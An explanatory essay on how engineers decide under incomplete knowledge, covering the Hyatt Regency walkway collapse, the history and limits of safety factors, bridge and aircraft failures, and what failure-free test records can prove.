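# Engineering under incomplete knowledge: safety margins, tried methods and the ethics of acting without certainty

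## What engineers must decide before they know enough

Engineers must decide what to build, and in what sizes and materials, before anyone has seen the finished thing in use. They work from calculations, tests, building codes and experience, which never cover everything that could determine whether a structure holds. Engineers and philosophers have given several conflicting answers to the old question of what justifies committing to a design anyway.

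Choosing the thickness of a steel rod is about as simple as engineering decisions get. The designers of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City had to make this choice for the rods that would hang two walkways from the roof, one above the other, across the lobby. The walkways, on the second and fourth floors, fell on July 17, 1981, about a year after the hotel opened. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), the report of the federal inquiry, gives the numbers.

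A span of walkway was about 30 feet long and a little over 8 feet wide. It weighed about 16,500 pounds according to the drawings, and the design called for it to bear a crowd of 100 pounds per square foot, which adds nearly 25,000 pounds. Two rods share that total, so each carries roughly 20,000 pounds per floor. The rods between the upper walkway and the roof hold up both floors, so each must carry as much as 40,700 pounds. The builders installed 1¼-inch rods. The steel specification of the time allowed a designer to load a rod to 60 percent of its yield stress (the stress at which steel begins to stretch permanently), which is 21,300 pounds for a rod of that size in the ordinary grade of steel. In *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, Bernhardt (2016) calculates that the 1¾-inch rods of the original design, which contained about twice as much steel, would have satisfied the code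 with an allowable load of 41,000 pounds.

The designer does not know most of the quantities in this sum. Nobody can know how large a crowd the walkway will ever hold, so the designer assumes a load of 100 pounds per square foot. The National Bureau of Standards estimated from a videotape shot minutes before the collapse that 63 people were on the two walkways. Their weight was about a twentieth of the crowd load the design allowed for. The walkways were about 8 percent heavier than the drawings implied. Cores from the concrete decks ranged from 2.91 to 3.59 inches thick, against a design thickness of 3.25. Five days after the engineers issued structural drawings, the parties agreed to add gypsum board for fire protection, and the bureau could not establish whether anyone revised the structure to account for it. Steel varies in strength from batch to batch, and the designer has to choose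 a rod diameter before the steel is made. The quality of the welds depends on the welder. The walkway may also fail in a way that the calculation does not cover.

### Load, strength and what is missing from the list

The load on a part is the force it has to carry, which here is the weight of the walkway and the people on it. The part's strength is the greatest load it can carry before it fails. A failure mode is a way of failing. For example, a rod can yield, a slender column can buckle, and a bracket under a varying load can crack by fatigue after years of service. A part has a separate strength for each failure mode, and it fails when the load exceeds any one of these strengths.

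Some of the doubt about load and strength comes from chance variation, such as gusts of wind or differences between batches of steel. This aleatory uncertainty remains however much anyone learns. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that study or testing could reduce, including doubt about whether the engineer's model of the structure is right. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat chance variation as a property of the structure and lack of knowledge as a property of the person analysing it. They also show how the two mix. For example, engineers estimate how much the wind varies from a limited run of records, so their estimate is itself uncertain.

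In a worked example from Li and colleagues, a part has an average strength of 50 units and an average load of 20, each with a known scatter, and the chance that the load exceeds the strength is about 0.27 percent. This assumes that the averages are correct. If the true average strength were 45, the same calculation would give about 1 percent, and an engineer with only a handful of test results could easily mistake 45 for 50.

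Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, instead call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not, so the same uncertainty can change category depending on who is modelling it and when. The walkway decks fit this view fairly well. The thickness of the concrete was a matter of chance to the designer before the pour, but afterwards it was fixed and anyone with a core drill could measure it.

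The walkways fell because the connections between rods and beams failed, which neither category quite covers. The thin rods did not break. Each passed through a hollow beam, made of two steel channels welded together along their edges, and a nut and washer underneath held the beam up. In the approved design, a continuous rod ran from the roof through the upper beam to the lower one, and each beam sat on its own nut. The fabricator's drawings replaced it with two rods, one from the roof to the upper beam and another from the upper beam to the lower. This left the force in the rod at the roof unchanged, but the nut under the upper beam now carried both walkways, twice its earlier load. Bernhardt reports that the connection held 18,600 pounds in tests, while the National Bureau of Standards put the greatest load at the time of the collapse at 21,400. The weld split, the steel around the hole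 bent upwards, and the beam dropped past the nut. The bureau counted 113 dead, while Bernhardt gives 114.

A better estimate of the crowd or of the steel in the rods would not have changed the outcome, and thicker rods alone would probably not have helped, since the connection gave way first. An engineer who distrusts a formula can widen the range of the estimate or order a test, but there is no estimate to widen for a failure mode that nobody has listed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may not know what condition defines failure, but their methods address only uncertainty about how the loads and strengths vary.

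Still, the Hyatt connection is an imperfect example of an unforeseen failure. The profession knew that a concentrated load can crush or bend a thin steel section, and the specification had rules about it. According to Bernhardt, the outside firm that finished the fabricator's drawings assumed that somebody had already designed the connection. The National Bureau of Standards concluded that without tests or a validated model nobody could be reasonably certain what load the connection would bear, but after testing copies in its laboratory, the bureau could predict the capacity. People could have closed this gap, whereas a failure mode unknown to the whole profession is harder to address because nobody knows which test to run.

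### Koen's engineering method

Billy Vaughn Koen, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, made this predicament central to his account of what engineers do. *Engineering Method*, an encyclopedia entry based on his book *Discussion of the Method* (2003), gives the book's definition of the engineering method as "the use of heuristics to cause the best change in a poorly understood situation", with the limit "within the available resources". *a critique of koen* (2011), an uneasy listener's response to one of his talks, quotes his later version, in which the situation is "uncertain" and the heuristics are "state-of-the-art".

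In the definition, the engineer's task is to cause a change, such as putting a walkway where there was none. Resources include time as well as money. "Best" means the most desirable trade-off among competing criteria, given how much each one matters, rather than an ideal. A chapter on the definition from the National Academies Press gives the example of comparing a Mercedes with a Mustang. A layman will name the Mercedes, while an engineer will usually reply that the two cannot be compared because each is presumably a best solution.

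Koen defines a heuristic as anything that gives plausible help with a problem but is "in the final analysis unjustified, incapable of justification, and potentially fallible". Schmidt (2006), in *The Engineering Method*, gives examples from his own field, structural engineering. Designers take the stress at 0.2 percent strain as a material's yield strength, then typically divide it by a safety factor of 1.67 to find the stress a part may carry in service. The 60 percent rule for the hanger rods is the same calculation. Schmidt's reason for following such rules is that "it usually works".

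The claim that a safety factor of 1.67 is "incapable of justification" is easier to accept if justification means proof. Many standing buildings show that 1.67 has been enough for parts and loads like theirs, but this doesn't prove it will be enough for the next building, which may differ in some way nobody has noticed. A margin on the stress in a rod also doesn't protect against a nut pulling through a beam.

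Scientists work under the same lack of proof, but they can usually wait. Schmidt writes that scientists seek to find out what is, while engineers seek to achieve what can be. A physicist whose data do not settle a question can respectably report that it remains open, but a designer has to specify a diameter on the drawing. If the designer suspends judgement, the hotel goes without its walkway or somebody else chooses the rod. The difference is one of degree, because a designer can also stop and order tests. But tests use up resources, and Bernhardt describes the Hyatt as a fast-track job on which construction often ran ahead of the finished design. *Engineering Method* points out that people built houses, bridges and pyramids long before there was any science to apply.

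Koen goes further and holds that everyone reasons by heuristics all the time, a claim he counts as another heuristic. But the word then covers both well-tested rules and hunches, and someone sizing a rod needs to tell them apart. In *Heuristics and Judgment* (2006), Schmidt relies on the profession's collective experience to distinguish them, and says that the most important thing for an engineer to know is how much he or she does not know. That is good advice, but people need time to follow it. At the Hyatt, a technician questioned the strength of the steel in the hanger rods, and by Bernhardt's account the project manager answered from memory.

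If heuristics are fallible, a collapse does not by itself show that the engineer did wrong. Koen's rule in *Engineering Method* is to judge engineers against the best practice at the time of the design. The Hyatt engineers fail even by that standard, because the connection did not meet the specification then in force. The engineer of record and the project manager both lost their licences after a finding of gross negligence. A weakness of the rule is that it also excuses anyone who followed accepted practice, even if that practice was wrong.

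### Two ways of being wrong

A designer can err by approving something that fails, or by rejecting something that would have stood or making it far heavier than necessary. A failure is hard to miss, but nobody recognises excessive caution as a mistake when it leaves a sound structure or an empty space, even though the extra money and steel might have done more good elsewhere.

Unless engineers learn more, reducing the risk of one of these errors tends to raise the risk of the other. Suppose an inspector must pass or reject connections that each need to hold 10 tons, but can only estimate their strength, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 2 tons. One connection can hold 9 tons and would fail; another can hold 13 and would stand. If the inspector passes every connection with an estimate of at least 11 tons, the weak one has a 16 percent chance of passing and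 the sound one has a 16 percent chance of being rejected. Raising the threshold to 13 tons cuts the weak connection's chance of passing to about 2 percent, but raises the sound one's chance of rejection to 50 percent. A better test that halves the standard deviation would bring both chances down to about 2 percent with the threshold at 11 tons.

A stricter safety rule tends to prevent engineers from accepting some unsafe designs but makes them reject more safe ones. Unlike a stricter rule, better knowledge or a better design can reduce both errors. If the Hyatt plans had kept the continuous rods, the upper connections would have carried half as much load. The National Bureau of Standards found that they would then have held that evening's crowd, although they would still have had only about 60 percent of the capacity the building code required.

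### Where the answers part

The oldest practice is to make each part stronger than the expected load requires, so that the extra strength covers errors nobody has listed. Other engineers stay close to designs that have worked, because use can reveal causes of failure that calculations leave out. Reliability engineers calculate the chance of failure from the variation in load and strength, and specialists in computer simulation add that engineers must also estimate the error in the calculation. Advocates of precaution hold that where the harm could be grave, engineers should wait for evidence of safety or go ahead only under the safeguards of an experiment. Their critics reply that deciding not to build can also harm people.

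These camps disagree about how much a good record should count in favor of a new design, who has to produce the evidence, and whether harm from building is worse than equal harm from not building. They also disagree about whether a calculated probability of failure should match the failure rate later observed, a question that *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (2025) addresses. The newest disagreement is over whether any of their answers apply to powerful AI systems.

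## Building in a margin: the factor of safety

The factor of safety is the strength a designer gives a part, divided by the load the designer expects it to carry. A steel rod with an average strength of 200 kilonewtons and an average load of 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes, has a factor of safety of 2.

Ordinary structural steel starts to yield at about 250 newtons per square millimetre, so this rod needs a cross-section of 800 square millimetres, or a diameter of about 32 millimetres. A rod that could only just carry the average load would have a diameter of about 23 millimetres and contain half as much steel. In *Factors of Safety*, the NASA manager Wayne Hale (2008) illustrates the need for a margin by asking what will happen to a stepladder that barely holds its owner if the owner gains weight over the holidays.

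Aerospace engineers also use the term margin of safety, which is easily confused with the factor. *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a NASA review (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012), defines it as a part's strength divided by its required strength, minus one. If the rules require a factor of 1.5, the rod must hold 150 kilonewtons, and since it holds 200, its margin is one third. Many textbooks outside aerospace subtract one from the part's actual factor of safety, which would give the same rod a margin of 1. A part with a margin of zero in the aerospace sense still has the full factor of 1.5, because it is exactly as strong as the rules require.

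### Caution that enters before the factor

Designers usually work from a load that service will rarely exceed and a strength that nearly every batch of steel will reach, rather than from averages. Suppose the rod's average load is 100 kilonewtons and its average strength is 200, but its designer uses 120 and 180 and then applies a factor of 1.5. The rod must hold 1.5 times 120, which is 180, so it just passes. It has a factor of 1.5 with no margin beyond that, yet its average strength is twice its average load. That ratio of 2 is the product of three layers of caution: 1.2 for the load, 1.11 for the strength and 1.5 for the factor.

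Many building codes set out these layers explicitly. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, by the philosophers Clausen and Cantwell, describes the usual method. The designer starts with a load that the real load has a 95 percent chance of staying below and a strength that 95 percent of specimens meet or exceed, then multiplies the load by one partial factor and divides the strength by another. The design passes if the adjusted load is no larger than the adjusted strength. Individual engineers add further layers. Kitplanes, a magazine for people who build their own aircraft, suggests an extra factor of 1.25 for anyone using typical instead of minimum material strengths, and of 1.2 to 2.0 for anyone unsure of the load. Applying both on top of the standard 1.5 would bring the total to between 2.25 and 3.75.

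A stated factor of safety means little to someone who does not know how the designer arrived at the load and the strength. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), a paper on British building codes, remarks on how strange it looks, in an age of computers, that engineers calculate loads and stresses to a hundredth of a percent and then add a margin of 50 to 100 percent.

### How the aircraft factor became 1.5

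The early factors were large round numbers. The designers of the Brooklyn Bridge in the 1870s made its cables about six times as strong as their load required. British codes of the late nineteenth century generally did not state the factor separately but included it in the stress they permitted for each material, much as the American steel rule for the Hyatt rods did a century later. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his flying machine to bear about five times his weight and testing every piece. Muller and Schmid (1978) quote the letter at the start of *Factor of Safety*, their history of the rule in the US Air Force.

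Muller and Schmid show that American aircraft designers had little basis for their belief, by the 1920s, that they were working with a factor of about 2. In 1924 the test pilot James Doolittle pulled a fighter out of a dive so sharply that the load on it reached 7.8 times its weight. The designers had built the aircraft to withstand 8.5 times its weight, so the true factor on that flight was about 1.09. The factor of 2 compared the aircraft's strength with the loads in manoeuvres pilots typically flew, and no rule stopped a pilot from exceeding those loads.

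Flight tests around 1930 did not settle what the factor should be either. Engineers measured the loads on the tail of another fighter and found they were two thirds of those in the design rules. One group assumed that the factor should be 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another group took the same measurements, assumed a factor of 1.5, and found that everything agreed. Muller and Schmid comment that nobody could have supported either value statistically.

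The US Air Corps first required a factor of 1.5 in 1930, for tail loads only, and in March 1934 it revised its design handbook to apply the factor to the whole structure. The same factor entered the civil rules that year and remains in the federal regulations for large aircraft. A. Epstein, who wrote Air Corps structural specifications in the 1930s, later said it came from an opinion about what was representative of flying in service. Aircraft were regularly flying at two thirds of their design load without incident.

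The long-circulated story that the factor of 1.5 came from aluminium does not fit the alloys' properties and dates. Raju and colleagues repeat the story, in which the common alloy of 1932 broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it began to yield. Muller and Schmid give that alloy's breaking and yield stresses as 55,000 and 32,000 pounds per square inch, a ratio of about 1.7. The alloy with a ratio near 1.5 came into use later, after the Air Corps had already applied the factor to aircraft tails.

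### Limit load, ultimate load and weight

Aircraft rules define limit load as the highest load expected in service, and ultimate load as limit load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. The structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation. Between limit and ultimate load it may deform permanently, but it must not break. If a crew exceeds limit load and damage is suspected, engineers must inspect the aircraft and repair any damage before it flies again.

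A factor of 1.5 is low for machines that stay on the ground. Codes for passenger lifts commonly require a factor of about ten for the hoisting ropes. Raju and colleagues found both low and high factors in a single project, NASA's Swift space telescope. Its flight structure had a factor of 1.4 where engineers had tested the strength and 2.0 where they relied on analysis alone. The mechanical equipment that supported the telescope on the ground had a factor of 5.0.

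The main reason is weight. A larger factor adds some steel to a heavy lifting frame, but an aircraft has to carry its extra metal on every flight. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA structural engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, gives a formula based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight rises with the factor to the power 0.604. Extrapolated far beyond those aircraft, the formula implies that a factor of 5 would roughly double an airframe's weight.

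Aircraft and spacecraft engineers make up for the thinner reserve by measuring loads in flight, testing full-size structures, inspecting them and forbidding some manoeuvres. When a calculation in 1999 showed that the tail of the space shuttle Columbia did not meet its requirement, NASA changed the shuttle's ascent path so that the critical load could not arise. NASA lifted the restriction after later flight data gave a better estimate of the loads.

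Engineers can also use the same knowledge twice to justify lowering a factor of safety. Raju and colleagues audited several NASA projects and found that engineers often justified a factor below 1.4 by saying that the loads were well known. But good knowledge of the loads was already the reason for allowing spacecraft 1.4 instead of 1.5, so it could not justify a second reduction.

### Breaking the wings

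Manufacturers check the factor of safety by bending the wings of a complete airframe, sometimes until they break. Boeing tested the 777 to breaking on January 14, 1995. According to Aviation Week, the test took two and a half hours and bent each wing about 25 feet before it snapped. Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* gives the breaking load as 154 percent of the maximum expected load.

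The Airbus A380 wing did less well in a February 2006 test. It carried limit load, according to AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006), and the engineers continued towards ultimate load. ATW's *Other News* (2006) reports that the wing ruptured between the two engines as the load rose from 1.45 to 1.5 times limit load. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* puts the break at 1.45, 3.3 percent short of the target. Airbus expected to strengthen the wing at certain points without redesigning it.

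The 777X came closer. The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test* reports that its structure failed at 1.48 times limit load, in the fuselage just behind the wing, where compression buckled the aluminium skin.

All three structures broke within about 3 percent of the required load. This is strong evidence that the calculations are accurate, at least for a new airframe under a steady load. It also shows how little strength these manufacturers add beyond the minimum. The 777 wing exceeded the required strength by less than 3 percent, which leaves its factor of safety well below 2. A single test on one airframe does not show how much other airframes of the same design will vary, or how cracks will grow over thousands of flights.

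If Airbus had not run the test, the A380 would presumably have entered service with a factor of safety of 1.45. Quite possibly nobody would ever have noticed, because the factor would have absorbed the error in the stress analysis.

### What a factor covers

Engineers often call the factor of safety a factor of ignorance, meaning that it stands in for everything they have failed to work out. Zipay and colleagues think this is a dangerous mistake. They list three things that the factor is meant to cover:

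- loads that accidentally exceed limit load in service
- bending beyond limit load that could endanger the structure
- parts that are within their manufacturing tolerance but thinner than the stress analysis assumed

They also say the factor of safety does not cover errors in the analysis or the computer model, poor design, statistical variation in materials, or manufacturing mistakes such as misdrilled holes or missing parts. If the extra strength saves a structure from a manufacturing mistake, they call this "merely a serendipitous occurrence".

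Loads above limit load do occur. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up in turbulence over Japan, in a gust that investigators judged to be well beyond the design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and reached up to five times the force of gravity, yet the crew regained control. Airliners commonly have a limit of about 2.5 times gravity, so a pull-out at five times gravity would ordinarily exceed even ultimate load. This aircraft was lighter because it had burned most of its fuel on a long flight, so its wings carried less load than they would have at the same acceleration with more fuel aboard.

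Zipay and colleagues have a good reason for leaving out variation in materials. Aerospace designers already use a low strength value from statistical testing, which allows for weak batches before they apply the factor. Their argument about analysis is weaker. They point out that the factor is older than computer models, and infer that it cannot have been meant to correct them. But the engineers of the 1930s made errors in analysis by hand, and some of them said that the factor was there to cover such errors. The group that interpreted the tail measurements with a factor of 1.5 believed that the extra 50 percent allowed for imperfect material, approximate analysis and poor knowledge of loads. In 1939, the head of the structures branch at Wright Field considered lowering the factor, but his colleagues dissuaded him. In an explanation that Muller and Schmid reproduce, they cited fatigue, inaccurate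 stress analysis and variation in the thickness of the metal, and added that the margin might also help an aircraft hit by shell fire.

NASA engineers disagree about what the factor of safety covers. Raju and colleagues say that it allows for the limits of the analysis, for workmanship and for ordinary variation in materials, but not for uncertainty about external loads. They leave that to a separate load factor, which shrinks towards 1 as engineers learn more. This nearly reverses the list from Zipay and colleagues. Both groups agree that the factor of safety does not compensate for badly made material or for a failure mode that the designers have misunderstood.

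The narrow list is therefore doubtful as history. It makes more sense as advice to designers, because a few modest errors can use up a factor of 1.5. Suppose the load is 15 percent higher than expected, the stress analysis is 15 percent too optimistic and the metal is 15 percent too weak. The factor would cover any one of these errors, but together they multiply to about 1.56, and the part breaks. If the loads engineer, the analyst and the buyer of the metal each assume that the factor will cover their own mistakes, they are all relying on the same margin.

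However, extra strength helps protect against any error that raises the stress or weakens the part, even one the designer did not have in mind, as long as the part fails in the way the designer calculated. Two famous bridges show both this benefit and its limit.

### The wire at Brooklyn and the wind at Tacoma

In 1878, when workers had already spun much of the Brooklyn Bridge's cables, the engineers discovered that the wire contractor, J. Lloyd Haigh, had been showing inspectors good wire and then delivering wire they had rejected. They could not remove the bad wire from the cables. Washington Roebling, the chief engineer, calculated that the cables would still be about five times as strong as necessary instead of six, though some accounts put the reduced figure at four. He had about 150 extra wires added to each cable, which contains more than 5,000. The bridge opened in 1883, and the same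 cables still hold it up.

A drop from six to five means the cables lost a sixth of their strength, and a drop to four means they lost a third. An aircraft part with a factor of 1.5 would fall to 1.25 if it lost a sixth of its strength. If it lost a third, it would fall to 1.0 and be just able to carry its limit load.

Roebling was lucky in one way, as Zipay and colleagues would presumably say, because nobody chose a factor of six with this fraud in mind. But a reserve that large will absorb most of the things that can go wrong with wire, so he needed little luck for it to absorb this one. He could also calculate how much margin remained, because Haigh's fraud had lowered the wire's tensile strength, which the design calculations already included.

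The designers of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, had no such protection. The bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Engineers who investigated for the federal government concluded that it could safely resist the steady forces, including wind, that designers of the time usually considered. The pressure of a steady wind rises with the square of its speed, so a bridge that can withstand a steady wind of 100 miles an hour has nearly six times the strength it needs at 42, a margin that on paper is about as good as the Brooklyn Bridge's.

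The deck was unusually slender, with girders 8 feet deep on a span of 2,800 feet, and it began to twist. The twisting changed the airflow around the deck, which made it twist further and take more energy from the wind with each swing, until it broke up and fell. The dangerous force came from the bridge's own motion, which a steady-wind calculation leaves out. The designers could have doubled or tripled the factor on the steady load without learning that the problem existed. Heavier steel might have helped by accident, because it would have made the deck somewhat stiffer. The bridge that replaced it in 1950 has open trusses 33 feet deep, which engineers chose after testing models in a wind tunnel.

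At the Hyatt, too, thicker rods would have put the extra strength in the wrong place. More generally, as Modlin and Zipay (2014) point out in *The 1.5 &amp; 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft &amp; Spacecraft*, a high factor does not guarantee that nothing will fail.

### What a margin costs

A safety margin adds weight, though less than people who want to cut it tend to assume. By the formula from Zipay and colleagues, lowering an aircraft's factor of safety from 1.5 to 1.4 would save about 4 percent of its structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 would save about 10.5 percent.

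They compare this with a simple estimate of the added risk. The estimate assumes that loads follow a bell curve centred on zero, that limit load lies three standard deviations out, and that every part has exactly its required strength. With a factor of 1.5, ultimate load lies 4.5 standard deviations out, and about 3 load events in a million exceed it. With a factor of 1.4, about 13 in a million do, and with 1.25, about 88. On these assumptions, raising the factor from 1.4 to 1.5 takes 4 percent of the weight and cuts the risk fourfold. This ratio is only a rough indication, because it depends heavily on the bell curve holding for very rare loads, which nobody has observed often enough to check.

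Careless margins cost more than deliberate ones. Zipay and colleagues object to the arbitrary uncertainty factors that engineers add early in a project, because the weight is almost impossible to remove later. They report that NASA budgeted $10,000 for every pound it took out of Apollo and $50,000 for every pound it took out of the shuttle. Raju and colleagues note that two parts with the same factor can have quite different chances of failing, depending on how much their loads and strengths vary, so some of the weight added by a uniform factor may not make the whole structure safer.

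A margin can also hide a weakness. Steel attachment rings connected the shuttle's solid rocket boosters to its fuel tank. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, investigators highlighted tests showing that the steel in these rings was weaker than the design required. The tested piece came from a ring that had already flown, and it was representative of the rings still in use. Nothing had broken, so the flights had given nobody a reason to check the steel. Engineers had less reserve for unexpected loads than they were counting on. The term "safety factor" can also mislead, as when NASA officials applied it to booster seals that were eroding when they should not have eroded at all.

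### Reasoning with a rule nobody derived

If the number 1.5 began as an opinion, a designer may wonder whether it is rational to rely on it. Clausen and Cantwell address this question using the advice that drivers stay three seconds behind the car in front. To choose the distance with the best expected result, a driver would have to weigh the value of arriving sooner against the probability and severity of a crash. Nobody has those figures, and trying to work them out while driving would distract the driver from the road.

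They therefore separate a decision method, a procedure people can follow, from a criterion of rightness, which defines what the best decision would be. On their account, safety-factor rules are decision methods. Designers follow these rules because they tend to lead to acceptable structures with the time and data available, not because a factor of 1.5 in itself makes a structure safe.

The rules also set a point at which a design counts as safe enough. The designer can then work on making it cheaper, without having to put a price on each further reduction in risk. Clausen and Cantwell call this satisficing with respect to safety, using the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. They add that "safe enough" is a value judgement, so a rule that looks purely technical contains a decision about how much risk people should bear.

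Clausen and Cantwell use an example from toxicology to show how a rule can give a more definite answer than the evidence supports. Scientists commonly divide a dose that is harmless to animals by 10 to allow for the difference between animals and people. In an invented case, rats show no harm at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the rule gives 0.4 as safe for humans. A statistical analysis of the same data puts the highest harmless dose for humans somewhere between about 0.15 and 33 milligrams per kilogram, so the true limit could be less than half of what the rule allows. With fewer data the statistical range would widen, but the rule would still give 0.4. Clausen and Cantwell say that people who rely on such a rule take an epistemic risk, because they do not know how large a danger they are accepting. They may still be right to use it when they need an answer and cannot wait.

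An old rule may have better reasons behind it than its users can give. Engineers adjust safety factors over decades in response to failures and new research, and a factor can still reflect what they learned after people have forgotten the reasons for it. Clausen and Cantwell admit that this makes old rules hard to evaluate, and they do not claim to know how good the data should be before engineers replace one.

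Losing the reasons for a factor can also do damage. Zipay and colleagues trace NASA's factor of 1.4 to a study for the booster of the X-20, a military spaceplane. The engineers paired it with a separate factor of 1.1 against yielding and did not intend anyone to use it alone, but NASA's programmes later accepted the 1.4 without the 1.1. A factor of 2.0 for untested structures spread similarly. Engineers agreed to it early in the shuttle programme for modifications to Air Force payloads that had already passed strength tests, and others later treated it as general permission to skip testing.

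Raju and colleagues argue that because the factor comes from historical experience rather than physics, engineers cannot simply apply it to kinds of structure outside that experience. A designer who uses a factor of 1.5 relies on the service record of earlier aircraft and assumes that the new one is similar enough for that record to apply.

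## Staying close to designs that have worked

Many engineers rely on service records more directly than through a factor of safety. They choose a design that has already worked and change it as little as the new job allows.

The best argument for staying close to designs that have worked is that use exposes a design to causes of failure its makers never listed. Calculations cover only the failure modes an engineer has thought of, and tests cover only the conditions the engineer has chosen to reproduce. A bridge that has stood for fifty years has survived frost, overloaded lorries, poor maintenance and combinations of these that nobody planned. If any of them could easily bring down a bridge of that type, it probably would have happened already. An engineer who copies the bridge benefits from this record without needing to know what the dangers were.

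In *Failed Bridges*, a book reviewed by The Happy Pontist (2010), the engineer Joachim Scheer found "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation". The bridges' engineers had usually left some possibility out of their calculations or done something that looks rash in hindsight.

Service can also expose a mistake in a test. De Havilland knew about fatigue when it built the Comet, the first jet airliner, and had pressurised a test section of the cabin well over ten thousand times. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after far fewer flights than that, because cracks had grown from the corners of cabin openings. The test section had lasted longer because engineers had overloaded it beforehand, which left the metal at the corners in compression and slowed the cracks. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, traces the oval windows of later airliners to these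 losses.

### Small changes and a way back

In *Discussion of the Method*, Koen expresses this kind of caution as heuristics, including "make small changes in the sota", "always give yourself a chance to retreat" and "allocate sufficient resources to the weak link". "Sota" is his abbreviation for the state of the art, the set of heuristics engineers use at a given time.

Engineers know that a heuristic has worked under certain conditions, but they seldom know exactly where it stops working. The closer a new job is to the old ones, the less likely the heuristic is to fail, and a way to retreat limits the damage if it does. For example, an airline that buys a new type of aircraft can keep enough old ones to fly its routes if it has to ground the new type. Engineers who follow the rule about the weak link spend their time and money on the part most likely to fail, which at the Hyatt would have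 been the connections rather than the rods.

None of these rules specifies how small a change must be, and Koen's list also includes "work at the margin of solvable problems", which favors larger changes.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of engineering, distinguished normal design from radical design in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In normal design, engineers know from the start how the device works and how its parts are usually arranged, and they can expect a new version along the same lines to do its job. In radical design, they don't know how to arrange the parts, or perhaps even whether the principle will work, so they can't presume success. Designing a jet engine was radical in the 1930s and is mostly normal today.

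Few engineers know the service history of every part they specify. Schmidt (2007), in *Engineering Knowledge*, gives the example of a standard steel bolt. Engineers say they know its strength because they can look it up in the steel manual, although they have never tested one. Codes and manuals store experience in a form that newcomers can use. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, after decades of fatal explosions, and a designer could follow its rules without having studied any of those explosions.

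Schmidt says that a heuristic that worked last time is "bound to be successful again" if the task is substantially the same. "Bound" is too strong, and a lot depends on what counts as substantially the same.

Tried methods are especially attractive when time is short. In 1935 the British government needed a way to detect approaching bombers, and the radio physicist Robert Watson-Watt and his assistant Arnold Wilkins proposed bouncing radio waves off them. That February they used an existing BBC transmitter to detect a bomber about eight miles away. The Chain Home radar stations that followed used wavelengths of around ten metres, because engineers already knew how to build powerful transmitters for those wavelengths. Shorter waves would have allowed smaller aerials and sharper beams, but nobody could yet produce them with enough power.

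Watson-Watt's maxim was to give the armed forces the third best, because the second best comes too late and the best never comes. The Chain Home radar stations needed masts up to 360 feet high, could not track aircraft inland and often missed low-flying ones. But they were keeping continuous watch by the spring of 1939, a year before British physicists built the device that made powerful short-wave radar practical.

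Radar had no service record in 1935. Watson-Watt had good reason to think the transmitters would run, given the record of radio equipment, but he needed trials with real aircraft to find out whether the system could detect bombers.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a device has run n times without failing, and the runs were independent and under the same conditions. If its chance of failing on each run is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate could be higher, but then the chance of n clean runs would have been less than one in twenty.

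After a hundred runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent. The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the loss of Challenger gave a bound of about 12 percent.

Aviation regulators ask for much more than this, requiring critical systems on airliners to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

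The 3/n rule requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine, to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Downer gives a figure of 114,000 years, which is only one billion hours. A system that failed once in a billion hours on average would have a 37 percent chance of running that long without a failure, and one that failed twice as often would still have a 14 percent chance.

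Butler and Finelli reach similar figures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

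Correcting faults as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the rate of improvement from data on six programs that earlier researchers had debugged. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In the tests of a military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A correction can also introduce a new fault.

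Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, its chance of running for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 95 percent chance of lasting about another 53. An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can be more confident. But if the claim goes far beyond the length of the test, nearly all of that confidence has to come from what the observer believed beforehand.

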